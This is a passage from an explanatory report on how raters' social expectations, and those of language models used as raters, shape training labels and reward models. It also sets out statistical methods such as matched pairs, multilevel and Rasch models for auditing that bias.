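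The agreement between models is also weaker than it looks. One of the figures for the African group is 21.45 per cent, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of people out of 169 but matches 145 out of 676, which is four times 169. The other groups' figures show the same pattern. The researchers therefore seem to have pooled the raters' summaries from all four models, which would make the models' results more alike. When the models' summaries came from the same dataset as the raters, the African group's figure ranged from 13 to 27 per cent and was the lowest of the ten groups for only two of the four models.

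### When a model replaces the rater

Developers also use language models as raters, either to choose between answers for training (AI feedback) or to score finished systems (model judging). These raters are products of pretraining and earlier human choices, and their biases, such as the penalty Nguyen and Lin found for Hispanic neighbourhoods, can enter the labels.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They measured the match in much the same way as Elle, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models weren't told whom to represent, they generally matched white raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than those with less education. They matched men and women almost equally well.

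Eleven of the models were available both with and without instruction tuning. The average gap between how well models matched white raters and Black raters was 0.089 for the versions with only pretraining and 0.047 for the instruction-tuned versions. This suggests that the gap starts in pretraining and that instruction tuning reduces it. Part of the gap may exist because each text had fewer Black raters, which makes their answers look less spread out. The gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for this, but most models still matched white raters better.

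The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. The table shows how far each group's average rating differed from the average for all raters, and how far the instruction moved the instruction-tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
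| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' ratings overstated how much more offensive Black raters found the comments, and showed a difference for women that was absent from the real ratings. For politeness, the difference for Black raters nearly disappeared and the difference for Asian raters was reversed. Telling the models to judge offensiveness as a Black rater lowered their match with real Black raters by 0.074. In models without instruction tuning, this kind of instruction improved the match for every group, so this particular problem seems to arise after pretraining.

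Other studies are more favourable to model raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that a Llama model given demographic profiles approximated people's ratings reasonably well, and its errors were generally no larger for minority groups. This doesn't contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, who tested whether a profile moved the ratings in the right direction, because a model that ignored the profile could also make equally large errors for every group.

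Model raters can also show less disagreement than people do. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.64, but the models disagreed with one another less than the people did and gave the highest harm rating about a third as often. Zhao and colleagues had found a stronger effect with street scenes, where models usually made the same choice for every demographic group. A developer who replaced a varied panel of people with several models could therefore mistake the models' similarity for agreement about harm.

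Model raters that agree with one another can still judge comments about some groups more strictly than others, as Sachdeva and Boudol found.

### Why it is hard to trace a bias to particular raters

To trace a reward model's bias to its raters, researchers need each rater's choices, some information about the raters, and a reward model that learned from those choices. Few public datasets allow this. For example, Kumar and colleagues used upvotes from unidentified Reddit users. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

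The details companies do publish are often vague. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Google's report on Gemini mentions considering diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but doesn't make clear whether these included collecting preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, lists who supplies the data as an open question.

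Some datasets do include information about individual raters or their ratings. PRISM, one of the datasets that Elle used, documents its raters' demographics in detail. HelpSteer2 originally contained only the average of five raters' scores, but its developers later released the individual ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which covers 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Half of them made at least 67 comparisons, enough to look for consistent habits in one person's choices.

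With data like these, researchers could train copies of the same base model on different raters' choices, as Goyal and colleagues did with toxicity classifiers. If only some of the resulting reward models penalised a dialect, the penalty would come from the choices of the raters those models learned from. If all of them did, it could come from the base model or from an expectation that all the raters shared. To find out which, the researchers would have to repeat the training with a different base model.

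## When is a rater's judgment an error, and when is it a fair disagreement?

Training reward models on different raters' choices can show whose choices led to a penalty for a dialect, but not whether the penalty was a mistake. To correct a label, developers need a standard for judging it wrong. If two raters count different numbers of rubbish bags, someone can recount them. A recount won't help when the raters agree on the number but only one calls the litter "a problem", because they disagree about how much litter is acceptable on a street.

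### Contested and confused concepts

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, drew a similar distinction using two statements about a picture. People can settle whether it is painted in oils by examining the paint, because they agree on what the words mean. They may still dispute whether it is a work of art, because they disagree about what should count as art. Gallie called concepts such as art essentially contested. He held that disputes about them are genuine and that each side can have respectable arguments, even though no argument will end the dispute.

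Gallie's model was an imaginary bowling championship with no points or referees, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team's supporters care most about speed and another's about direction, though everyone accepts that both matter. Raters can disagree about disorder in much the same way, by giving different weights to graffiti and broken paving.

But disorder doesn't meet all seven of Gallie's conditions. It is a failing rather than an achievement, and unlike Gallie's bowling teams, people who disagree about it don't all claim to follow the same original model. Pennanen (2021) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's thesis, that the thesis's obscurity led to diverging interpretations. Jacobs and Wallach use "essentially contested" more loosely, for any construct with several understandings that depend on context and may conflict.

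Gallie also recognised that some apparent contests are only confusions, in which people use one word for two things. If one rater takes "toxic" to mean "contains swearing" and another takes it to mean "shows contempt", asking about each separately would end their disagreement. Goyal and colleagues asked separate questions, and the average ratings of their African American and control pools were far apart on toxicity for 12.4 per cent of comments and on insults for 8.5 per cent, but on profanity for only 0.8 per cent and on threats for 0.5 per cent. The last two figures may be low partly because few news comments contain swearing or threats, and raters will rarely disagree about something that is almost always absent.

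### Does the score measure the right thing?

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat this as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. For content validity, researchers must say which understanding of a contested construct they are using and measure all of it. Discriminant validity concerns whether the scores also measure something else. If a classifier gives poor streets higher disorder scores than equally clean and well-kept rich ones, it is partly measuring poverty. Similarly, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites evidence that scores on many AI safety tests correlate strongly with a model's general capability, so they may not measure safety separately.

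An example from Jacobs and Wallach helps to distinguish a measurement error from a disagreement about values. American health programmes looked for the patients with the greatest care needs using software that treated the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had different access to care from white patients with the same needs, so their past costs were very different. Only 18 per cent of the patients one such model selected were Black. People could agree completely on the programmes' aim and still see that the measurement had failed.

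The second example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements could be true, and a tool like COMPAS can't meet both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides understood fairness differently. They argue that people should debate such values openly, because a mathematical dispute tends to exclude the people the system affects.

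When raters disagree about toxicity, one of them may have made an error, or they may fairly disagree about what should be allowed. A rater who flags "I saw his ass yesterday" because they think it insults someone has misread the sentence. Another rater may understand it correctly and still think a public forum shouldn't allow the word "ass".

### Asking for facts and applying the rule afterwards

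Developers might hope to avoid disputes about values by asking raters only about facts and having a program apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this approach with 3,373 online workers in the United States and Canada. They used 2,000 items in each of four settings. Each setting had a simple rule, which an item broke if it had any one of three features.

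For every item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each feature was present, and a program turned their answers into verdicts. Another 20 saw the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision. The last column of the table shows how much higher the average violation rate was when the verdicts came from the first group's factual answers.

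| Setting | Features that break the rule | Gap in violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing at an office or school | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
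| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

People were less likely to find a violation when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. If the facts alone decided the matter, the two methods would have given the same rates. People judging the rule directly were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present. Any one feature breaks the rule, so small differences add up. For example, if the chance of marking each of three features falls from 10 to 7 per cent, and the answers are independent, the violation rate falls from 27 to 20 per cent.

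The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals on which the factual raters had disagreed among themselves. For comments, the setting closest to toxicity, the figure was only 3.5 per cent, no more than chance could produce at the usual 5 per cent cutoff. The average gap for comments was still significant, so the effect there seems real but small.

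Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference. The people judging the rule may have known more about the situation, so a third group answered the factual questions with some context, such as whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school. Their answers still differed from the rule judgments on average. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of violated it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features first.

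The researchers suggest that people gave items the benefit of the doubt because wrongly finding a violation could hurt someone, whereas wrongly calling a skirt short only describes it badly. Standard decision theory shows how this would work. Someone who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should find a violation only if:

probability of a violation > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

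The cutoff is 50 per cent when both mistakes are equally bad, and 75 per cent when a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed breach. A rater who is 60 per cent sure that a skirt is short would then call it short but not call it a breach of the dress code. The difference is in the label equation's threshold *t*, which here depends on the question as well as the rater.

People may also have considered a rule's purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes how judgments of rule violations depend on both a rule's text and its purpose. For example, a small logo on a shirt violates the text of a dress code that bans images, but few people would think the code was meant to ban logos like that. The study found that recent language models follow human judgments on both text and purpose, although the wording of the prompt and the answer scale also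 affected their answers.

Balagopalan and colleagues used older classifiers that learned only from labels. They trained one version on the factual labels and another on the rule judgments, then tested both against people's rule judgments of new items. In all four settings, the version trained on factual labels was less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. It lost about as much accuracy as a model would from adding 20 to 40 per cent noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching from factual labels to rule judgments improved accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1 per cent.

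The test favoured the second version because its training and test labels came from the same kind of question. Someone who wants strict enforcement could reply that the factual labels were right and the people judging the rule were too lenient. But a developer who expects factual labels to reproduce people's decisions will end up with a harsher system. Balagopalan and colleagues name the Perspective API as a system that uses factual labels to enforce rules about toxic content. A city that used a formula based on counts of litter and graffiti to identify disordered streets could similarly include streets that residents would tolerate.

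Direct rule judgments also have a weakness, because raters may not give everyone the same benefit of the doubt. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that prejudice doesn't explain their results, since the gap was largest for meals and dogs. That is a good argument about the gap, but the study did not test whether people are equally lenient towards every dialect or neighbourhood.

### Inviting opinions or enforcing a standard

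Instructions also determine whether raters' own views belong in the labels. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Descriptive labelling invites raters to give their own views, which a researcher needs when studying beliefs about hate speech. Prescriptive labelling asks raters to apply one written standard, which a company needs when enforcing a content policy.

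To show the difference, one study randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

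Agreement of 73.9 per cent is not much better than the roughly 67 per cent expected by chance. Raters who received the short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed on. Many datasets come with little more than a short definition, so their labels may be mostly personal opinion even when the question sounds objective.

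The guidelines increased agreement, but as with the Chicago observers' rules, that doesn't make them neutral. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines cover every case and that implicit biases may persist even under explicit guidance.

How to interpret a disagreement between raters depends on their instructions. If they were told to apply a written standard, a disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the standard is unclear. If they were asked for their own views, it may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake. When the instructions don't say which task is intended, nobody can tell which labels need correcting. The Chicago research on disorder avoided this problem by keeping two records, one of residents' opinions and one from observers who followed written rules.

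*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check of whether a set of labels fits better with one shared truth or with a separate truth for each rater. The check could help developers decide which assumption to use for a task. But if most raters share an expectation, their labels may appear to reflect a shared truth.

### Whose judgment should count?

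Whether developers collect opinions or write a rule, they have to decide whose to use. This choice matters when, for example, most raters have marked the AAE post "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, or have marked a street in a poor neighbourhood as disordered although the photograph shows only a little litter.

A representative sample of the public is appealing because everyone may use the website or pay for the street cleaning, and random selection gives nobody's view special weight. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object that people are neither equally well informed nor equally affected. Most of a representative American sample would not speak AAE, so the majority could condemn the post without understanding it. The public might also know the poor neighbourhood only by reputation. Few datasets come from a representative sample anyway.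 Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a common source of raters, are disproportionately white and young.

The people a text targets are more likely to understand it, and they are harmed if a system misjudges it. Suvarna and colleagues therefore want the target group's labels to be the gold standard for toxicity. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds that a majority vote often hides that group's opinion. But the AAE post doesn't target anyone, and the person it affects most is probably its author, whose post may be removed. Fluent AAE speakers would probably recognise the phrase as harmless. Recruiting Black raters may not be enough, though, since Black and white participants in *Annotators with Attitudes* found AAE posts about equally offensive.

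The street affects its residents, street vendors, and anyone the police might stop if the city acts on the label. Residents can also share the expectation, as Black residents of Chicago did when they reported more disorder in Black areas. Fleisig and colleagues warn that relying on affected groups gives them extra work that may bring them little benefit.

A written rule applied by trained raters is predictable, and people can read it and challenge it. It can also limit what raters consider. If they judged the street only on visible litter and damage, without knowing its location, the neighbourhood would have much less influence on their ratings. But the assumptions of whoever writes the rule affect every label. If the rule bans a list of words, trained raters will all agree that the AAE post breaks it. A rule against insults would allow the post, but only if the raters know the phrase. A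 disorder rule that counts public drinking would still penalise people who have nowhere private to drink.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) defends a fourth option, which is to keep the full distribution of labels instead of reducing them to one answer. Plank argues that more than one label is often plausible, so a single "correct" label discards information. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument even for tasks that people usually consider objective, such as medical decisions.

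A full distribution of ratings would show that 60 out of 100 raters objected to the AAE post, but the website would still have to show or hide the post. The distribution would also include any mistakes. If those 60 raters misread the phrase, their misreading would look like a point of view. If the neighbourhood's reputation influenced 90 out of 100 raters of the street, the result would look like a broad consensus. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from genuine variation is still an open challenge.

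The two cases need different solutions. Raters of the AAE post need to understand the dialect, however their labels are combined. For the street, a written rule is the best way to record what is there, but it can't determine how much litter is acceptable. Residents have a stronger claim to decide that than strangers looking at photographs. None of the four options can identify, on its own, a mistake that most of the chosen raters share.

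### A test for suspect judgments

Developers often treat a rater who disagrees with the majority as unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues trace this habit to two meanings of "bias". In statistics, a rater is biased if their labels are consistently far from the correct value, and developers often take the average label as correct. In everyday use, bias means prejudice. Suppose ten raters judge a post written in African American English, and only one of them knows the dialect. If that rater alone finds the post acceptable, they count as biased in the statistical sense, while the average may be biased in the everyday sense.

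Another approach is to ask raters to check their own reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label the logical relation between 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label. At least a month later, the same people saw all the explanations without names and said whether each one made sense. They rejected 221 of their own 1,933 explanations. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement between raters from 0.35 to 0.50, so much of the disagreement remained.

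Most disagreements between raters in preference data also seem to be more than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a study of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were pure error.

Rechecking finds slips well, but it is less likely to reveal a social expectation, because a rater who believes that a neighbourhood is rough will probably still believe it a month later. A more useful criterion for expectations is that **a judgment is suspect when it changes with a cue that the rater would not defend as relevant**. To apply it, researchers change the cue while keeping the rest of the item the same, and they ask raters whether that cue ought to affect the answer.

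Courts provide a clear example. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn gave judges a case adapted from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was, which was legally irrelevant, and the judges ruled more often for the sympathetic one. Few judges would defend sympathy as a reason for their decision. Law students were less influenced in a later experiment, so professional experience doesn't guarantee that people will ignore irrelevant cues.

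Some social cues are relevant to a rating. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that hate speech depends on who is speaking and to whom. A rater can defend accepting a reclaimed slur between friends but objecting when an outsider uses it. It would be harder to defend rating an ordinary greeting as ruder because it is in African American English. Relevance also depends on what raters are asked. A neighbourhood's name is irrelevant to how much litter a photograph shows, but it could be relevant to how safe the street is at night.

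The criterion separates the three reasons for disagreement in the label equation. One rater may have a stricter threshold, which involves no cue. Someone who considers street vendors disorderly and says so has expressed a value that others can dispute. A rater who adds two points because of the neighbourhood's name, but agrees that the name shouldn't matter, has made an error by their own standards. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) groups values, beliefs, opinions and assumptions as "subjectivity" and recommends clearer instructions for all of them. That may be reasonable advice for running a labelling project, but it treats a false assumption about a neighbourhood like a considered view about vendors.

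When a rater changes a judgment, the new one may be better or worse. When Sap and colleagues told raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, fewer called it offensive. If that information helped raters understand the words, they could defend using it, and the original label is doubtful. The new label would be suspect if they only wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

One objection to this criterion is that a rater may defend a bad cue. A rater might say that streets in the named neighbourhood are more disordered on average. Even if that is true, the label is supposed to describe this street, so the developer can rule out the average as evidence. Another rater might openly say that a Black author's words deserve less tolerance. By this criterion, that is a disagreement about values rather than an error. The developer can still reject the view, but should do so in the written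 instructions, where everyone can see it, rather than as a technical correction.

Raters may also be unaware of what influenced them, or unwilling to admit it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking raters which cues should matter before showing them any items. Researchers can't apply the test to a single label, because they don't know how that rater would have judged the item without the cue. They need evidence from many items or many raters. Some cues can't be separated from the evidence. Peeling paint is a sign of neglect, which raters can reasonably count as disorder, but it also suggests that the residents are poor, and repainting the wall in the photograph would remove both signs.

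## How can labels and models be audited for social expectations?

An audit for social expectations estimates *b* in the label equation, which is how far a social cue moves a rating when the content stays the same. Auditors can't estimate *b* from a single label, so they need many ratings and a way to hold the content constant. They can measure the content separately and adjust for it, or compare items that have the same content but different cues. If they can do neither, they can still compare raters, but this shows only how *b* differs between raters.

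### Adjusting for separately coded content

In the first method, people other than the raters code each item's content under fixed rules, as the observers in Chicago did for litter and graffiti. The auditor then uses regression to predict the ratings from the coded content and the cue. The cue's coefficient is the estimate of *b*. Coders can also apply fixed rules to text. Of the 1,340 chatbot conversations that Homan and colleagues analysed, 656 have a separate code for degree of harm (benign, debatable, moderate or extreme).

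This method works on existing datasets, but it is less precise when the cue and the content usually occur together. If their correlation is *r*, the auditor needs 1/(1 − r²) times as many items to estimate *b* as precisely as if the cue and content were unrelated. That is 2.3 times as many for a correlation of 0.75, like the one between violent crime and the Black share of Chicago's neighbourhoods, and about ten times as many for a correlation of 0.95. More items don't help if the codes are too coarse. If conversations about one group tend to fall at the worse end of "moderate", the regression will count that difference as an effect of the group.

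The coders may also share the raters' expectation. Suppose raters add 2 points to streets in a stigmatised neighbourhood, and coders who recognise the neighbourhood add 1.5 points to their own scores for the same streets. If each point of coded disorder raises a rating by one point, the regression will estimate *b* as 0.5 instead of 2. Coders should therefore work without captions or place names. Nobody can hide a comment's dialect from the person coding it, so that person needs to be fluent in the dialect.

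Using the raters' own consensus as the benchmark is even riskier. Chew and colleagues analysed sentence pairs that four people had labelled and later rechecked. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the error rate varied more between sentence pairs (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between raters (0.30). When they instead counted labels that the rater later rejected, the standard deviations were 0.05 for sentence pairs and 1.19 for raters. An auditor using the first definition would rewrite the confusing items, while one using the second would retrain the raters. The estimate of 1.19 is rough because there were only four raters, but the choice of benchmark clearly matters.

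### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair audit, the auditor chooses the items so that the cue and the content are unrelated from the start. Suppose an auditor finds 40 pairs of street images with equal amounts of litter. In each pair, one image gets a caption naming a neighbourhood with a bad reputation and the other gets a caption naming a neighbourhood with a good one. Raters score the first kind 0.4 points more disordered on average, and the 40 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. Then:

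standard error = 1.0 ÷ √40 = 0.16

t = 0.4 ÷ 0.16 = 2.5

If the captions had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in fewer than 2 per cent of such audits. The auditor can judge whether 0.4 points is a lot by comparing it with the effect of litter. If moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of litter adds 0.5 points, the caption's effect is 80 per cent as large as the difference in score between a fairly clean street and a fairly dirty one.

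The 95 per cent confidence interval for the caption's effect runs from 0.08 to 0.72 points, or from 16 to 144 per cent of the effect of litter. The audit is therefore good evidence that the caption matters, but it does not estimate the size of its effect precisely. An audit with 40 pairs would also miss a true gap of 0.4 points about 30 per cent of the time. The auditor would need about 200 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points.

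Several details of the design affect the result:

- Two streets with equal litter may still differ in other ways, such as broken paving. The auditor can deal with this by swapping the captions for half of the raters. If the first image looks worse by an amount *d*, one half of the raters will produce a gap of *b* + *d* and the other half a gap of *b* − *d*, which average to *b*.
- If ten people rate every pair, the auditor has 400 differences but still only 40 pairs of streets. Treating all 400 as independent would make the standard error too small. Averaging the ratings within each pair first avoids this.
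- If every pair uses the same two neighbourhood names, the result applies only to those names. One of them might make people think of a port or a motorway, so the auditor should use several names of each kind.
- Questions about the raters' own identity should come after the ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how raters draw on lived experience, uses this order for its control group so that the questions don't influence the labels.

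Pairs can also be unlike the text that raters or models normally see. Reward models consistently scored mainstream English above African American English when a program had translated the text, but not when people had written both versions. An auditor who chooses only borderline items will probably find a larger effect than in ordinary data. The posts in *Activating the Annotator* contain no slurs or explicit threats. The researchers chose them because someone with experience of the targeted group might read them differently, and therefore describe their effect sizes as an upper bound.

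Auditors can give the same pairs to a trained model. They can test thousands of pairs because fatigue doesn't affect a model's scores, and neither does the other half of a pair when each half is a separate query. If a caption adds 0.4 points to the raters' scores and 0.6 to the model's, the labels can't fully explain the caption's effect on the model. But the prompt has to stay the same within each pair, because details unrelated to the cue can also change a model's answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of ten questions about hate speech, four of their nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers, with the odds falling by a factor of between 1.3 and 1.8.

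### Separating items, raters and groups

Real datasets are rarely as tidy as 40 matched pairs. Each rating has an item in common with some ratings and a rater in common with others, and ordinary regression wrongly treats them all as independent. A multilevel model gives every item and every rater its own term. For rater *j* and item *i*:

Rᵢⱼ = g + vᵢ + uⱼ + b·sᵢ + c·Gⱼ + d·sᵢ·Gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

*g* is a constant, *v* is how high the item tends to score for reasons other than the cue, and *u* is how high the rater tends to score. *G* is 1 if the rater belongs to a particular group and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *c* measures whether the group is stricter in general, and *d* measures whether it reacts differently to the cue. Fitting the model requires raters who have each judged several items, some with the cue and some without. It also requires coded content or matched items, because otherwise *b*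 will include any real difference between items with and without the cue.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) fitted models with only item and rater terms to several safety datasets, then added the raters' demographics. Adding demographics improved the fit in all but two datasets, even after a penalty for the extra terms, but reduced the variation between raters by an average of only 5.25 per cent. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that demographic differences can be real and still explain little.

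Groups such as South Asian women or older Black men raise a further problem, because a dataset may contain only a few raters from each. Homan and colleagues used Bayesian multilevel models, which pull the estimate for a small group towards the overall pattern. In the simplest case:

estimate = w × group's average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = n ÷ (n + variance within groups ÷ variance between groups)

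The model's estimate for each group is a weighted average, like the one that described how a rater combines evidence with an expectation. If the variance within groups is ten times the variance between them, the group's own ratings get a weight of 0.5 when it has 10 raters and 0.9 when it has 90. An observed gap of 0.6 points would become 0.3 for the small group and 0.54 for the large one. For a combination such as South Asian women, the model starts from what ethnicity and gender predict separately and adjusts that prediction only as far as the data support.

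This reduces false alarms, but it also understates real differences for small groups, which are often the groups an audit is meant to protect. It cannot make up for missing raters either. Homan and colleagues report that education had a distinctive effect among the ten Indigenous raters, but if their education was similar to that of the other raters, only about two of them had not gone beyond high school.

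### Does a rater's severity change with the target?

Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners want to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the marker. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to the hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol later used to test language models. The data cover 50,070 comments and ten questions about matters such as respect, insult and violence. The model is:

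ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next less hateful answer. The comment's hatefulness is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, the rater's severity is α, and τₖ is the difficulty of moving up to answer *k*. A question about genocide has a high δ because few comments go that far. If θ is 1, δ is 0.5 and τₖ is 0, a rater with a severity of 0 will choose the more hateful of the two answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for a rater with a severity of 1.

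The model can estimate raters' severity only if they score some of the same comments. If one rater saw only vicious comments and another saw only mild ones, nobody could tell whether their scores differed because of the comments or the raters. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each rater 20 ordinary comments, each of which went to about four people, and six from a reference set ranging from supportive to genocidal. Chains of shared comments connected all the raters. The estimates of both hatefulness and severity had a reliability of 94 per cent, meaning that error accounted for about 6 per cent of their variation.

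Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used these data to test whether raters' severity depends on whom a comment targets. They fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then subtracted each rater's severity for the first set from their severity for the second. A positive difference, or "lean", means that the rater flags comments about Black people more readily. Among 4,276 raters, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. A lean of 0.35 multiplies the odds of choosing a more hateful answer by e^0.35, or 1.42, when the target is Black instead of white.

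They then fitted a single model with an extra term for each combination of rater and target group, which gives a significance test for every rater. The two methods gave similar leans (a correlation of 0.77), but most of the individual terms were not significant, as expected when raters had judged an average of no more than about six relevant comments each. At the cutoff the researchers used (p < 0.10), more than 400 of the 4,276 raters would appear to lean by chance alone. The test is therefore better for choosing whose labels to read closely, as the researchers suggest, than for declaring a particular person biased.

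More labels per rater would help, but Zhang and Çöltekin note that people who label crowdsourced data often contribute only around 20 labels each to a model's training data. If a rater has judged ten items with a cue and ten without, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of that rater's *b* is 0.45, which is larger than the caption effect in the worked example.

In their third test, Sachdeva and colleagues replaced the terms for individual raters with terms for each combination of rater's race and target's race. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters each flagged comments about their own group significantly more readily. The researchers call this "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because the data contain no correct rating to compare with. The raters might be overreacting, or they might notice something others miss.

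The study's way of identifying the cue also has a weakness, because the raters themselves decided which group each comment targeted. Their agreement on this was between 0.60 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect. If a rater's expectations affect whom they think a comment is about, those expectations affect the cue as well as the rating.

All three tests miss an expectation that every rater shares, because it becomes part of the comments' own scores (θ). The median of −0.03 for white raters therefore shows only that they were close to the norm that all the raters had set together, not that they were neutral.

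Auditors can measure raters' beliefs directly instead of guessing at them from race or age. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), researchers asked 857 people how warm and how competent they considered each of eight social groups. They also used Rasch models to estimate how readily each person found hate speech in posts that mentioned each group. With such data, an auditor can check whether people who hold a particular stereotype rate the posts differently. A difference would not prove that the stereotype caused it, because some other attitude could affect both the stereotype and the ratings.

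Before comparing groups' scores, auditors should also check that the questions work the same way for each group. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that its questions worked differently for older and younger raters, and for raters with different personalities. Answer scales can also fail, even when raters agree. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should always be harder to reach than "agree". The nine language models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested agreed closely on the question about violence (0.758), but the estimated difficulty of its answers was out of order.

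### Agreement within and between groups

Auditors who have no coded content, matched pairs or linked ratings can ask whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, combine the two kinds of agreement in a ratio:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that the group is not distinctive. To test whether a higher or lower value could be due to chance, researchers randomly reassign the raters' demographic profiles many times while leaving each person's ratings unchanged. They recalculate the index each time and count how often the shuffled groups produce a value at least as extreme as the original.

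In the 350 chatbot conversations in DICES, white men had the highest index, at 1.26 (0.218 ÷ 0.173). Asian women had the lowest, at 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Neither men nor women had a significant index overall, which is why combinations of characteristics are worth checking. But there were only nine white men and nine Asian women. Some combinations of race and age had just two people, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

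A group can also have a high index because its members agree little with everyone else, even if they don't agree strongly with each other. In D3, a dataset of social media posts that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, people over 50 in China and culturally related countries had one of the highest values (2.2). Their agreement with each other was an unremarkable 0.137, but their agreement with everyone else was only 0.061.

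Agreement measures are the easiest audit to run and the least able to detect an expectation that groups share. Such an expectation raises agreement both within and between groups, so an index that compares the two stays near 1. The index also doesn't distinguish social expectations from differences in strictness or values. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the high agreement among white men to their strong tendency to call conversations safe, which could come from any of the three.

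Ordinary datasets often have too few raters per item for this method. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course on what AI developers can learn from survey research, gives about three labels per item as typical. At that number, if a group makes up 10 per cent of the raters, fewer than 3 per cent of items will be labelled by the two or more members needed to measure agreement within the group. Goyal and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate pools of raters. The pools didn't overlap, which makes the comparison cleaner, but the control pool had no African American or LGBTQ members, so it doesn't resemble an ordinary crowd of raters.

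### Records that make an audit possible

Developers have to keep the necessary records when they collect the labels, because they usually can't reconstruct them later. Four are essential:

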